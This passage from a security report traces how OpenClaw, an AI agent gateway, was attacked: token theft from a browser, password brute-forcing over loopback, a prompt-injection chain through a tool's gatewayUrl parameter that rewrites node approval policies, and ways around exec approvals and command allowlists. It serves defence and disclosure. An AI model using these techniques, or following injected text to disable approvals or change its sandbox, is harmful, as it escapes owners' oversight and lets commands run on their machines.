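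2. The Control UI saved that address without checking it or asking the owner.
3. It connected to the new address as soon as it loaded. The opening message of a connection contains the gateway token, which the browser had stored from earlier use, so the attacker's server received the token.
4. A stolen token was enough to log in to a gateway on the public internet. The attacker's server could not reach a gateway on loopback, so the malicious page opened a WebSocket connection to it from inside the owner's browser. The gateway did not check the `Origin` header and accepted the connection, and the page logged in with the token.
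5. The token carried the scopes `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals`. The page used them to change the exec approvals so that the gateway would no longer ask the owner before running a command.
6. It then changed the place of execution from the container to the gateway machine.
7. Finally, it sent a shell command with `node.invoke` and `system.run`, the same pair that carries the agent's commands to nodes. The command ran on the owner's computer.

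The sequence took milliseconds once the page loaded, and the owner did not have to type or approve anything. Step 5 was necessary because, according to depthfirst, OpenClaw at the time asked users to confirm dangerous commands by default. Under the later default of `full` and `off`, an attacker with the same access would have no prompt to disable.

The page had operator access and could edit the setting that sends the agent's commands to the container, so the attack worked without breaking the container. A stronger container would have made no difference as long as the same token could turn it off.

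The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, fixed the flaw. The Control UI now prompts the owner before connecting to a new gateway address. Updating does not cancel a token that an attacker already has, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well as update.

### Guessing the password from a web page

Less than a month later, Elad Luz and his colleagues at Oasis Security took over a gateway without stealing a token, in an attack that became known as ClawJacked. It also began with a web page that opened a WebSocket connection to loopback, but the page had to guess the owner's password.

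By then the gateway checked the `Origin` header, but only for clients that identified themselves as the Control UI or the web chat. The developers had seen no need to check the origin of connections from programs that do not run in a browser, such as OpenClaw's command-line client. Because clients state their own type, Luz's page could claim to be the command-line client, and the gateway ignored the header that gave the page's real origin.

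The gateway normally allowed ten login attempts in 60 seconds and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that. It exempted loopback connections from both restrictions and did not record their failed attempts. Luz made more than 300 guesses a second with a script in a browser. At that rate, a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute and one of 100,000 takes five or six minutes. Under the normal limit, the longer list would have taken about a week, and the victim would have had to keep the page open throughout.

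After guessing the password, the page still had to pair as a new device, but the gateway approved pairing from loopback without the owner's confirmation. This gave the page a paired identity and administrator access. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports a complete demonstration in which a script on an unrelated website guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. The report also says an attacker could have run shell commands on any paired node, but does not report demonstrating this.

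The attack depended on a weak password. Oasis Security claims that a password chosen by a person "doesn't stand a chance", which is true of passwords on common lists and simple variations of them. A random password is much harder to guess. At 300 guesses a second, trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about 22 years. The random token that OpenClaw uses when the owner sets no password was too long to guess. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" for this reason.

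Whether the attack worked also depended on the owner's browser. Luz found that Chrome and Edge allowed the connection without a warning in early 2026. Both had begun to ask permission before a public page contacted the local network, but the prompt did not yet cover WebSocket. Firefox's prompt covered WebSocket, but by default only for people who used its strict tracking protection. Safari blocked the attack from any page served over HTTPS, because it does not let an encrypted page open an unencrypted WebSocket connection, even to loopback.

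OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. Kodem's *CVE-2026-32025* lists three changes. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct browser connection, regardless of the declared client type. It also applies its limit on failed logins to browsers on loopback, and it no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the Control UI. Any one of these changes would have hindered the attack Luz described, so a mistake in one should not make the full attack possible again.

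| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | depthfirst; another person reported the same bug | Elad Luz and colleagues, Oasis Security |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| What the victim did | Opened a malicious link or page in a browser that held the gateway token | Opened a malicious page while running a gateway with a guessable password |

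### Why loopback did not stop the browser attacks

Loopback blocks connections from other machines, but it does not restrict which programs on the same machine can connect or who wrote the code they run. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, and that code connects from the user's own computer. A script from a hostile website therefore had the same network address as the owner's command-line client when it connected to the gateway.

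GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection that delivers the token. This is a second reason loopback did not protect against CVE-2026-25253, since neither loopback nor an ordinary firewall prevents a browser from contacting an outside server.

An SSH tunnel to a remote gateway would not have helped either. The tunnel opens a port on the loopback address of the owner's laptop and connects to the gateway from the gateway machine's own loopback address. If a page in the laptop's browser had tried the right port, its connection would have looked local to the gateway.

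The exposure counts are also an incomplete measure of risk, because both browser attacks could reach a gateway on loopback, which an internet scan cannot detect. An owner who closed the public port in response to the February headlines was safe from direct connections, but a gateway with a weak password remained open to ClawJacked until it was updated.

### Demonstrated attacks and confirmed exploitation

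Researchers demonstrated both browser attacks on working software, but the evidence that criminals used them is much weaker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates how far exploitation of a flaw has progressed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives CISA's 3 February rating as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept was public but CISA did not list active exploitation. MITRE (2026), in its own investigation of OpenClaw, also attributes the one-click attack to a security researcher. For ClawJacked, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* shows a CISA rating of "none" and a statistical forecast of a 0.09% chance of exploitation.

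The honeypots cannot settle the question because they recorded strangers connecting directly to an exposed port. A browser attack begins when an owner visits a web page, and a honeypot has no owner browsing the web on it. Victims of ClawJacked would also have had little to report, because the gateway did not log failed guesses from loopback and showed no prompt when it paired the attacker's device.

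Claw Times describes one case with a real victim, in which a seller offered access to a chief executive's computer and advertised the contents of its OpenClaw installation, including conversations with the agent, a company database and API keys. Because the seller was offering access to the computer itself, the intruder may have entered by a route unrelated to OpenClaw. The listing shows that criminals valued what the agent had stored, but it is not evidence that anyone had used an exposed port, a proxy or a browser attack to get it.

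## What access to the gateway lets an attacker change

An attacker who logs in to a gateway with a full operator credential gets a shell on its nodes and can also read secrets and conversations, approve new devices, schedule jobs and change the rules meant to restrain the agent. An administrator's credential lets an attacker reconfigure the whole installation. A cloud worker's short-lived credential would limit them to a fixed list of gateway methods.

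These powers are more dangerous in combination. The list of nodes shows an attacker which machines exist, and each node's execution policy shows what would stop a command there. If one credential can read and relax that policy, run the command and approve a new device, the attacker can use that device to return without breaking in again.

### The powers in each scope

`operator.read` covers conversations across the whole gateway, and OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* states that it is not a privacy boundary between people who share the gateway. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.22* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.3.22, a client with this scope could request the configuration or the channel status and receive credentials embedded in the channels' URLs. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) list a fix in version 2026.2.14 for a similar leak, in which the skills status report included raw configuration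 values.

A client with `operator.write` can also read other people's conversations through the agent, because by default an unsandboxed agent with tools can read and search every session on the gateway. One of the gateway's HTTP interfaces was meant only to invoke a limited set of tools. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115* (2026) reports that, until version 2026.2.14, anyone with a gateway token could also use it to start new agent sessions and insert messages into existing ones. Those sessions could then run any commands the tool policy allowed. OpenClaw now blocks the session tools on that interface unless the owner allows them.

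Someone with both `operator.approvals` and `operator.write` can ask the agent to run a command and then approve the request. Before version 2026.2.2, `operator.write` was enough for both steps. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), a client could send `/approve` as a chat message, and the gateway processed it through an internal connection with higher privileges.

`operator.pairing` does not let a client approve an operator device with more scopes than the client has. Accepting a machine in the node role and approving a node's shell commands both require `operator.admin`. A non-administrator client that logs in with a paired device's token can manage only its own entry.

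An attacker with `operator.admin` can also assign roles to other people. Configuration edits can turn off the sandbox, weaken the login or enable a plugin, and plugins run inside the gateway process.

These divisions protect an owner only if the stolen credential has limited scopes. An attacker who steals the gateway's shared token or password gains most of these powers at once.

### What survives a restart or a password change

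Restarting the gateway ends its open connections but leaves saved changes in place. Changing the shared password locks out anyone who had only the old one, but many of the changes an attacker can make do not depend on that password.

| What the attacker did | After a restart | After a change of the shared password |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in with the shared password | Can log in again | Cannot log in again with the old password |
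| Copied API keys | Keys still work | Keys work until their issuer cancels them |
| Paired a device | Pairing remains | Device still has its own token |
| Created a scheduled job | Job remains | Job still runs |
| Edited the gateway's configuration | Edit remains | Edit remains |
| Relaxed a node's execution policy | Policy remains on the node | Policy remains on the node |

OpenClaw stores each device's approved roles and scopes in a database and gives operators separate commands to revoke its token. Scheduled jobs continue after the conversation that created them ends, and the gateway can run jobs it missed while it was off when it starts up again. Jobs run inside the gateway, so they do not have to log in again.

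The execution policy is easy to miss during a clean-up because each node keeps its own copy. An owner could reinstall the gateway, pair the same machines again and still have a build server that accepts the attacker's programs.

### From one tool call to a node's approval policy

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe how an attacker who influenced a single tool call could have obtained an operator's powers. The three researchers, from Texas A&M University, reconstructed the attack from the code changes that repaired it. They do not report running it from start to finish. It has three stages:

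1. The attacker redirects a connection. Some of the agent's tools accepted a parameter called `gatewayUrl`, the address of the gateway to contact, and did not check it. A tool call could therefore make the gateway machine open a connection to the attacker's server. The attacker first needed a way to trigger such a call. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) says that this ability usually belongs to authenticated operators and trusted automation. Version 2026.2.14 closed the route with two changes. OpenClaw's *fix(security): prevent gatewayUrl SSRF* makes the message-sending code ignore addresses that come from the agent. OpenClaw's *fix(security): restrict tool gatewayUrl overrides* limits the tools to the gateway's own port on loopback and any remote gateway that the owner has configured.
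2. The connection discloses the token. If the tool call supplied an address but no credential, OpenClaw added the stored one and sent it to that address. The attacker needed a server that the gateway machine could reach. Mier, in *Security*, a code change, made the connection fail unless the caller supplies a token or password explicitly. OpenClaw (2026) included this repair in version 2026.2.3.
3. The attacker rewrites a node's approval policy. They log in to the gateway with the stolen token and use `node.invoke` to send a node the command `system.execApprovals.set`. This adds a program of their choice to the node's list of permitted commands, and a later `system.run` can execute it. The attacker needed a valid operator credential, a network route to the gateway and a connected node that accepted the command. Version 2026.2.14 blocked the policy commands in `node.invoke` and directed operators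 to a separate group of methods, `exec.approvals.node.*`.

Mier's fix was released before the other two. From version 2026.2.3 to 2026.2.13, an attacker could still redirect a connection, but the connection carried only a credential the caller had supplied. The whole chain therefore worked only on versions older than 2026.2.3. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the token leak fix to a later change, which makes the chain appear to have remained exploitable for longer.

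Two of their references are also wrong. They cite GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) for the redirected connection and the token leak, but it covers CVE-2026-25253, the Control UI flaw that a malicious web page could exploit. They cite GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026) for the policy change, but it concerns forged approval fields in ordinary shell requests. The code changes they quote do support their account of each flaw. However, GitHub rates the redirection flaw high and the forged-approval flaw critical, which weakens their claim that three moderate flaws combined into a serious one.

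The fix to `node.invoke` mainly limits credentials with fewer scopes. A client with only `operator.write` can no longer use the command relay to rewrite the policy. However, the token in the CVE-2026-25253 attack carried `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals`, so an attacker who stole it could probably have used the separate policy methods instead.

GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) includes an advisory of 2 July 2026 on a related token leak in another part of the program. A message-forwarding feature could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. This leak was harder to exploit than the one in February because the attacker would have needed a program listening at that address. Mier's repair had made one connection function require explicit credentials, but the gateway's credentials could still leak through message forwarding.

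### Whether the chain was unauthenticated

Suwansathit and colleagues call the chain "unauthenticated" in their abstract and conclusion. The word normally means that the attacker can reach a service but has not logged in to it. In their account, however, the attacker changes the approval policy "as an authorized operator". The GitHub advisory on the redirected connection also says it is "not a drive-by issue for arbitrary internet users" in an ordinary installation.

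The word fits better if it refers to what the attacker has at the start. Someone who hides instructions in an email needs no gateway credential, because the attack chain steals one. But the chain works only if the agent reads the email, the model follows the instructions, and the session has a tool that accepts the address. "Credential theft through prompt injection" would be more accurate.

The difference affects which defences work. A stronger password would not have stopped the theft, because OpenClaw itself sent the credential to the attacker. Keeping the gateway on loopback would have stopped the attacker from logging in from outside, unless they could reach it another way, such as through the owner's browser.

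Security databases make the same mistake. VulnCheck initially rated the `/approve` flaw as requiring no privileges, although its description said the attacker needed `operator.write`. It corrected the rating the next day.

Under OpenClaw's current default, injected text can trigger an unreviewed shell command without this chain. The chain was more useful against owners who sandboxed the agent or required confirmation, because an attacker with a stolen operator credential could remove those restrictions.

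### What 470 advisories measure

Suwansathit and colleagues also classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's WebSocket interface accounts for 121 of them (25.7%), more than any other part of the system. It also has the most advisories rated Critical or High, with 7 Critical and 47 High.

| Part of the system | February snapshot, 190 advisories | April total, 470 advisories |
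|---|---|---|
| Gateway WebSocket interface | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command filters | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| All other parts | 12 (6.3%) | 45 (9.6%) |

The researchers did not update all of their text after February. Their detailed discussions still give 40 advisories for the gateway, 13 of them High, and 35 for message channels. The April figures are the ones to use for totals, while the detailed breakdowns describe the earlier, smaller set.

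The number of advisories depends heavily on how hard people looked for flaws. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of the month, about 12 a day, and 247 from March to mid-April, about 5 a day. The software's flaws are unlikely to have fallen by more than half in March. OpenClaw had become famous within weeks, and researchers were still filing new reports while the developers merged fixes for earlier ones.

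One mistake can also produce many advisories. Thirteen of the message-channel advisories describe the same error, in which OpenClaw recognised permitted senders by names that the senders could change. OpenClaw had separate code for each chat service, so each had its own version of the flaw. A project with shared code for this check might have received a single advisory for an equally serious mistake.

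The gateway's total is still informative because so many of its advisories are severe and the gateway controls the other parts. The total does not show how many of the 121 flaws an outsider could use without a credential, and it cannot show whether OpenClaw is less secure than another agent that has received less attention.

### When an operator's action counts as a flaw

OpenClaw's developers trust authenticated operators, so they consider many reports of powerful operator actions to describe intended behaviour. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists reports that the developers close without action, including complaints that one operator can read another's conversations on a shared gateway and that pairing a node does not add a separate approval step for each shell command. The developers describe exec approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", which help prevent mistakes but do not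 isolate hostile users from one another.

The maintainers do accept reports of clients or models that exceed their permissions. They fixed the `/approve` flaw, the exposure of passwords to `operator.read`, and all three stages of the Texas A&M chain. Miggo's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* includes the project's usual statement that operators remain trusted unless an attack crosses a separate policy, approval, allowlist, sandbox or authentication boundary. So running a dangerous command with `operator.write` is expected behaviour, but using `operator.write` to approve a command that requires `operator.approvals` is a vulnerability.

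Suwansathit and colleagues criticise the assumption that anyone who may run commands on a node may also change the approval policy for those commands. They recommend a separate protocol for policy changes, with stricter access. They also propose one central check that would distinguish requests from an operator, the agent and another agent session. They think the three-stage attack was possible because no single check covered the whole path from the tool call to the shell.

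The developers' position is strongest when a node uses the default `full` policy, because a client that can run any command under the node host's account can usually edit that account's files, including the approval policy. Denying the client a special method for changing the policy would then add little protection. Using separate gateways, as the developers advise, would add more.

When the node uses an allowlist, the harm an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on whether it lets them change the list. Suppose an automation script may run only the test suite on a build server. Someone who steals its credential is limited to the tests unless they can also add programs to the list, either directly or through a permitted command, in which case they can run anything. A policy change also affects commands from other users and from the agent, so it can do harm long after the attacker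 has disconnected.

Separating the two permissions is therefore worthwhile for owners who have set a strict policy. It does little for owners who keep the default, under which the permission to run commands already lets its holder change the rules.

### How later versions restricted the agent and its operators

OpenClaw's developers separated operators from the model more strictly than they separated operators from one another. The agent's `gateway` tool could once change the gateway's configuration, although a list of protected settings was meant to stop it from changing the sensitive parts. An advisory of 25 April 2026, in GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), reports that the list omitted the sandbox policy, plugin activation and the gateway's own authentication, among other settings. If the model had access to the tool, injected text could lead it to make lasting changes to these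 settings.

Version 2026.4.20 extended the gateway's guard against configuration changes by the agent to more settings, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). Ten days after that advisory, GitHub published another about the same guard. The developers maintained the list of protected settings by hand, and it had not kept up with new settings, according to Vulners' *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a fix that instead makes the gateway reject the agent's configuration changes unless it specifically permits them. The advisory rates the flaw high because the guard separates the model from the operator, and "the model/agent is not a trusted principal".

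The current `gateway` tool has no action for writing the configuration. It can still read settings, install updates and restart the gateway at the owner's request. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the agent must make other changes through a separate tool that translates its request into one of a fixed set of operations. A person has to approve the change if the session has restricted permissions, but with Full Access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without approval.

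This change removes a direct route from injected text to arbitrary settings, but an unsandboxed agent that can run any command on the gateway machine may still be able to edit the configuration file through the shell. Owners who also restrict the shell benefit most from the change.

OpenClaw added named roles for people. A role limits a verified user's scopes and sets which agents they may use and how much access they have to other people's conversations. In the project's example, a maintainer can run tools and approve commands, while a guest can view other people's sessions, continue their own and run commands only in a sandbox. If that sandbox is unavailable, the guest's session fails rather than falling back to the gateway machine or a node.

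OpenClaw's sandbox does not contain some external command-line agents, such as Claude CLI, because they run their own tools on the gateway machine. A guest with permission to view other sessions can also read every agent's full transcripts, including tool output, except in private drafts.

Roles also make it easier to withdraw access. When an administrator changes someone's role, the gateway closes that person's connections and applies the new limits when they reconnect. It also stops giving lasting device tokens to operators who log in with a verified identity, because these tokens are not tied to a person and could bypass the role's limits.

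A role cannot restrict `operator.write` to a person's own work, since that scope still covers tool use and ordinary node commands across the whole gateway. Roles also don't apply to someone who logs in with the shared token or password. A team that introduces roles but keeps a shared password in its old scripts still has a credential that bypasses those roles.

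## How commands to nodes are approved, and how the checks failed

A shell command for a node must pass two checks, one on the gateway and one on the node machine. If the owner has set a strict policy, these checks are the last limit on an attacker or manipulated model that can send commands but cannot change the settings. Researchers found several ways around the checks in February and March 2026, and the developers reworked much of the approval procedure in response.

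### The gateway's list and the node's policy

The gateway has a list of command names it may relay to nodes and another of names it must block. OpenClaw calls this policy coarse, since it matches whole names such as `system.run` and ignores the shell text inside the request. An owner can use it to block shell commands on every node at once, but not to permit one shell command and block another, because requests to list a folder and to erase a disk both go out as `system.run`.

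The node's exec approvals check the contents of the request by determining which program the command would start and comparing it with the policy stored on the node. Each agent has its own allowlist, so a permission granted to one agent does not extend to another. The policy covers only how a command starts, so once a permitted program is running, it can change any file that the node host's account can change. The node also cannot distinguish an injected command from one the owner asked for.

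Pairing and the approval of a node's command surface settle only whether the gateway may send shell commands to a machine at all.

The two checks run on different machines but are not independent. An operator with enough authority can edit a node's exec approvals from the gateway, as the attacker with a stolen token did in the Texas A&M chain. An optional setting also makes the node accept every program that the agent's skills refer to, using a list it gets from the gateway. OpenClaw intends this setting for installations where the gateway and the node share a trust boundary. An attacker in full control of the gateway can therefore often loosen the node's policy before sending a command. The node's check is more useful against a client or model with less authority.

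### Which commands need a person's approval

The `security` and `ask` settings work together. The outcome also depends on whether the command is on the node's allowlist:

| `security` | `ask` | Command on the list | Command not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | any | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | `off` | Runs | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs | A person decides |
| `allowlist` | `always` | A person decides | A person decides |
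| `full` | `always` | A person decides | A person decides |
| `full` | `off` | Runs | Runs |

The person can allow the command once, allow it always or refuse it. "Allow always" normally saves a lasting entry in the allowlist, but the prompts continue under `ask=always`.

A newer setting, `mode`, combines the two older ones and adds the value `auto`. Under `auto`, listed commands run without review, and OpenClaw sends the others to an automatic reviewer before it asks a person. For a node, the reviewer may handle only simple commands that start one known program directly. OpenClaw sends most wrapped commands to a person because the gateway cannot inspect the record of program identities that the node holds in memory.

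A separate fallback setting applies when a command needs a decision and no approval interface is reachable. In May 2026, OpenClaw listed `full` as the default fallback, which lets the command run. If an owner had turned on prompts without changing the fallback, commands could therefore run unapproved whenever the approval app was offline. By July the default was `deny`.

### The wait between approval and execution

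Suppose an owner has set the build server to ask about unlisted commands, and the agent wants to run a test script there. The request proceeds as follows:

1. The gateway creates an approval request with its own ID. The tool call returns immediately with that ID, and the command has not run.
2. The gateway announces the request to connected operator clients, such as the Control UI and the Mac app. It can also forward the request to a chat, where someone answers with the ID and a decision.
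3. If the person approves, the gateway forwards the command to the node. The node checks it, runs it and reports back to the agent's conversation. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, by default, the request expires and the command does not run.

A client needs the `operator.approvals` scope to answer an approval request through the gateway's own methods, and OpenClaw's developers advise treating that scope as equivalent to permission to run commands remotely. In Slack, Matrix and Microsoft Teams, a request can by default be approved from the chat that produced it, so a person who is allowed to command the agent there may be able to approve their own command. In Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw checks a list of approvers instead.

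A node may run a command several minutes after the owner approves it. An attacker who can change something relevant during that delay can make the node take a different action from the one the owner approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

### What an approval must bind

Say the owner approves `./test.sh` in the folder `project` on the build server. The approval is sound only if everything that determines the effect of the run is either fixed when the owner decides or checked again before the command starts. Changing one element at a time shows what that includes:

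- The requester: if a client can mark its own request as approved, the owner's decision has no effect. A valid approval has to come from someone entitled to give it, and it should apply only to the agent and conversation that asked.
- The exact command: the text that the owner reads, the text that the policy checks and the command that the node runs have to be the same.
- The directory: `./test.sh` is a different file in every folder.
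- The target node: a clean-up script that is harmless on a build server could delete the only copy of the data on a storage server.
- The contents of the script: someone can rewrite the file without altering a character of the command line.
- A single use: an approval that remains valid after the run lets someone start the command again when the owner no longer expects it.

Environment variables belong on the list too, because they can change which code a program loads. Each of these bindings was missing or incomplete in some version of OpenClaw.

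### One failure for each missing binding

CVE-2026-28466 let a client forge approval for its own commands. The gateway used internal fields to tell the node that someone had approved a command, but it did not remove those fields when a client included them in a `node.invoke` request. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a client with valid credentials could therefore run any command on connected nodes. Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* gives a leaked gateway token and a paired device's token with `operator.write` as examples of sufficient credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) classifies the flaw partly as a "confused deputy", a program that a less trusted party induces to use its authority on that party's behalf. Unlike the `/approve` flaw, in which a client with too few permissions answered a real pending request, CVE-2026-28466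 did not require an approval request to exist.

In CVE-2026-26325, an OpenClaw node could check one command and run another, according to Sonatype, a company that tracks flaws in software components. A request contained the command in two forms, a line of text and a list of separate arguments. With the fix, both the gateway and the node reject a request if the two forms don't match.

The same binding failed twice more. OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) describes a flaw that let the approval screen show different text from what the node would run. The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.11. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) describes an error that a security improvement introduced. Version 2026.3.1 rewrote some commands during approval, and the rewritten command could run a local script that the approved one would not have run. Any step that changes a command after the check can make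 the executed command differ from the approved one, even when developers add the step for safety.

A folder's path may contain a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) reports that someone could redirect such a link after a command was approved but before it ran. The command would then run in a different directory, even though the path in the request had not changed.

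OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) explains that approval requests did not have to name a node, so an approval meant for one machine could be used on another on the same gateway. OpenClaw now requires the node's identity in the request, stores it, and refuses the run if the command goes to a different machine. This prevents a client from using an approval for a test server on the owner's laptop, for example.

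The developers needed two attempts to fix the approval of scripts. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes the first flaw, which let a caller get approval for a script and then rewrite the file before it ran. After an initial repair on 7 March 2026, OpenClaw recorded the script's contents for a fixed set of interpreters, the programs that execute scripts. Some less common script runners were missing from that set, so OpenClaw stored no copy to compare with and skipped the final check. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), the advisory for this second flaw, reports that the second repair reversed the rule, so that OpenClaw now refuses to run an approved interpreter command unless it can identify exactly one local file to record. The developers later made the same reversal in the guard on the agent's configuration changes.

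Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes the last gap, which let a client reuse an earlier approval with different environment variables if it knew the approval's ID. The fix ties each approval to the arguments, the directory, the agent, the conversation, and a hash of the environment variables (a short value that changes if any of them does).

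| Missing binding | Flaw | What the attacker needed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | CVE-2026-28466 | A gateway token, or a device token with `operator.write` | 9.4 (OSV), 9.9 (GitLab), 10 (Averlon) | 2026.2.14 |
| Exact command | CVE-2026-26325 | Access to `system.run` on a node with an allowlist that asks about other commands | No score from Sonatype | 2026.2.14 |
| Target node | GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj | An approval for another node on the same gateway | 6.9, Medium (OSV); Low (Cybersecurity Help) | 2026.2.23 |
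| Directory | GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc | The ability to redirect a link on the node | 6.5 or 5.9 (OSV) | 2026.2.25 |
| Single use and environment | GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2 | The ID of an approval from the same context | Medium (Corgea), Low (OSV) | 2026.2.26 |
| Script contents | GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53 | Approval for a harmless script and the ability to rewrite it | 8 (VulnCheck), 9.4 (OSV) | 2026.3.11 |

An owner who relied on approvals needed five of these releases to close all six gaps.

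### Why the severity scores differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the scoring system, CVSS, has two versions in current use. OSV's *GHSA-3p2x-hjxj-c7rv* scores the directory flaw 6.5 under the older version and 5.9 under the newer one. Other differences are matters of judgement. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.11* scores the script flaw 8, while OSV's *CVE-2026-32978* (2026) scores it 9.4. OSV's two entries for this flaw also differ on whether the attack is complex. Cybersecurity Help's *Incorrect authorization in OpenClaw* (2026) rates the reuse of an approval on another node as Low, yet it lists a high impact on system integrity, where OSV lists a low one. Corgea repeats the project's Medium rating for the environment flaw, while OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) rates it Low.

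The scores also depend on what an approval is for. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj*, the developers rated a similar bypass Medium because they regard approvals as guardrails for trusted operators. The same bypass is more serious for an owner who relies on approvals to restrict what a limited credential can do.

The score also depends on whether the node counts as a separate system, as it did for the flaw that let sandboxed agents reach nodes. The entry for CVE-2026-28466 records a high impact on systems beyond the vulnerable one, which raises its score to 9.4. OSV's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), on a later bypass of node approvals, records no such impact and gives a score of 7.7. The preconditions in the table are a better guide than the scores to whether a flaw affected a particular owner.

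### Why command filters misread the shell

An approval covers one run, while an allowlist specifies in advance which commands are allowed. OpenClaw checked commands against its allowlist by parsing their text to identify the program and its arguments. The shell parses the text again when the command runs, using far more complicated rules. Wherever the two interpretations differed, an attacker could write a command that passed OpenClaw's check but that the shell executed as something else.

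Suwansathit and colleagues examined three such bypasses that the developers fixed as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February 2026. The filter incorrectly determined where the command's parts began and ended in one case, which program would finally run in another, and which options would be in force in the third. The researchers attribute all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it. One fix required a new module because the existing code could not represent the kind of program involved.

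Fixing individual flaws did not prevent similar ones. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), from 18 February, describes a filter that checked a command before the shell expanded it, which means before the shell replaced shorthand with actual values. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026), from 2 July, describes the same type of error on Linux and macOS nodes. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion*, the later flaw could let an approved command read a file on the node that the policy was not meant to expose, possibly including OpenClaw's own configuration. An attack required an authenticated operator connection or some influence over the agent, as well as a node that approved some commands automatically. The flaw had a severity score of 7.1 and was fixed in version 2026.5.18.

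Further advisories from the middle of 2026 show the same difficulty in other parts of the policy:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026) describes a way around rules that permit a program only with certain arguments. It scored 7.6, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.5.12.
- The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists an error in how the allowlist matched path patterns. It scored 7.7, and the repair came in version 2026.5.18.
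- CVE-2026-62228 let callers exceed their permissions by exploiting differences between the gateway's environment and the node's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 7.7 under the newer version of CVSS and 8.8 under the older one. Version 2026.6.5 fixed it.
- Another entry in the NixOS tracker concerns a program that starts other programs, which attackers could use to get around the binding of lasting approvals. Versions before 2026.6.9 have this flaw.

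The last of these resembles a February flaw. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* reports that when a person chose "allow always" for a harmless command inside such a wrapper, OpenClaw saved the wrapper as trusted instead of the program inside it, so later commands in the same wrapper could run without a prompt. Version 2026.2.22 recognised a few known wrappers and saved the inner program. In the newer flaw, a wrapper still got past the binding, and the repair took four more months of releases.

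OpenClaw's filter has since become stricter about text it cannot interpret. It rejects several kinds of shell expansion and, in allowlist mode, does not support redirecting a command's output to a file. By default, only six simple text utilities can run without an explicit allowlist entry, and the filter refuses them if they come with a file name or an unrecognised option. Harmless commands fail more often as a result, but the filter now tends to block commands it was not written to handle.

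Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw either model how the shell will interpret each command or start permitted programs directly, without a shell. Starting programs directly is more robust, because no shell can then interpret the command differently from OpenClaw. Modelling the shell would require the developers to reproduce its behaviour exactly on every supported system. Neither remedy controls what a permitted program does once it starts. An owner who puts a programming language such as Python on the list of permitted programs has permitted almost anything, since Python will run whatever code it receives. An optional setting requires approval when the code is part of the command itself, but an ordinary entry for Python still permits any script file unless the owner restricts its arguments.

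### The stored plan

For commands that need a person's approval, OpenClaw now relies on a stored plan, called `systemRunPlan`. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone sees the request, the node prepares a plan with the exact arguments, the full path of the working directory and, where applicable, the environment, the location of the program and a record of one script file.
2. The gateway saves the plan with the approval request.
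3. After the person approves, the gateway sends the node the saved plan. It does not use a new copy of the command from the client. If the client has changed the command, the directory, the agent or the conversation in the meantime, the gateway rejects the run.
4. The node checks the recorded script again and refuses to run it if the file has changed.

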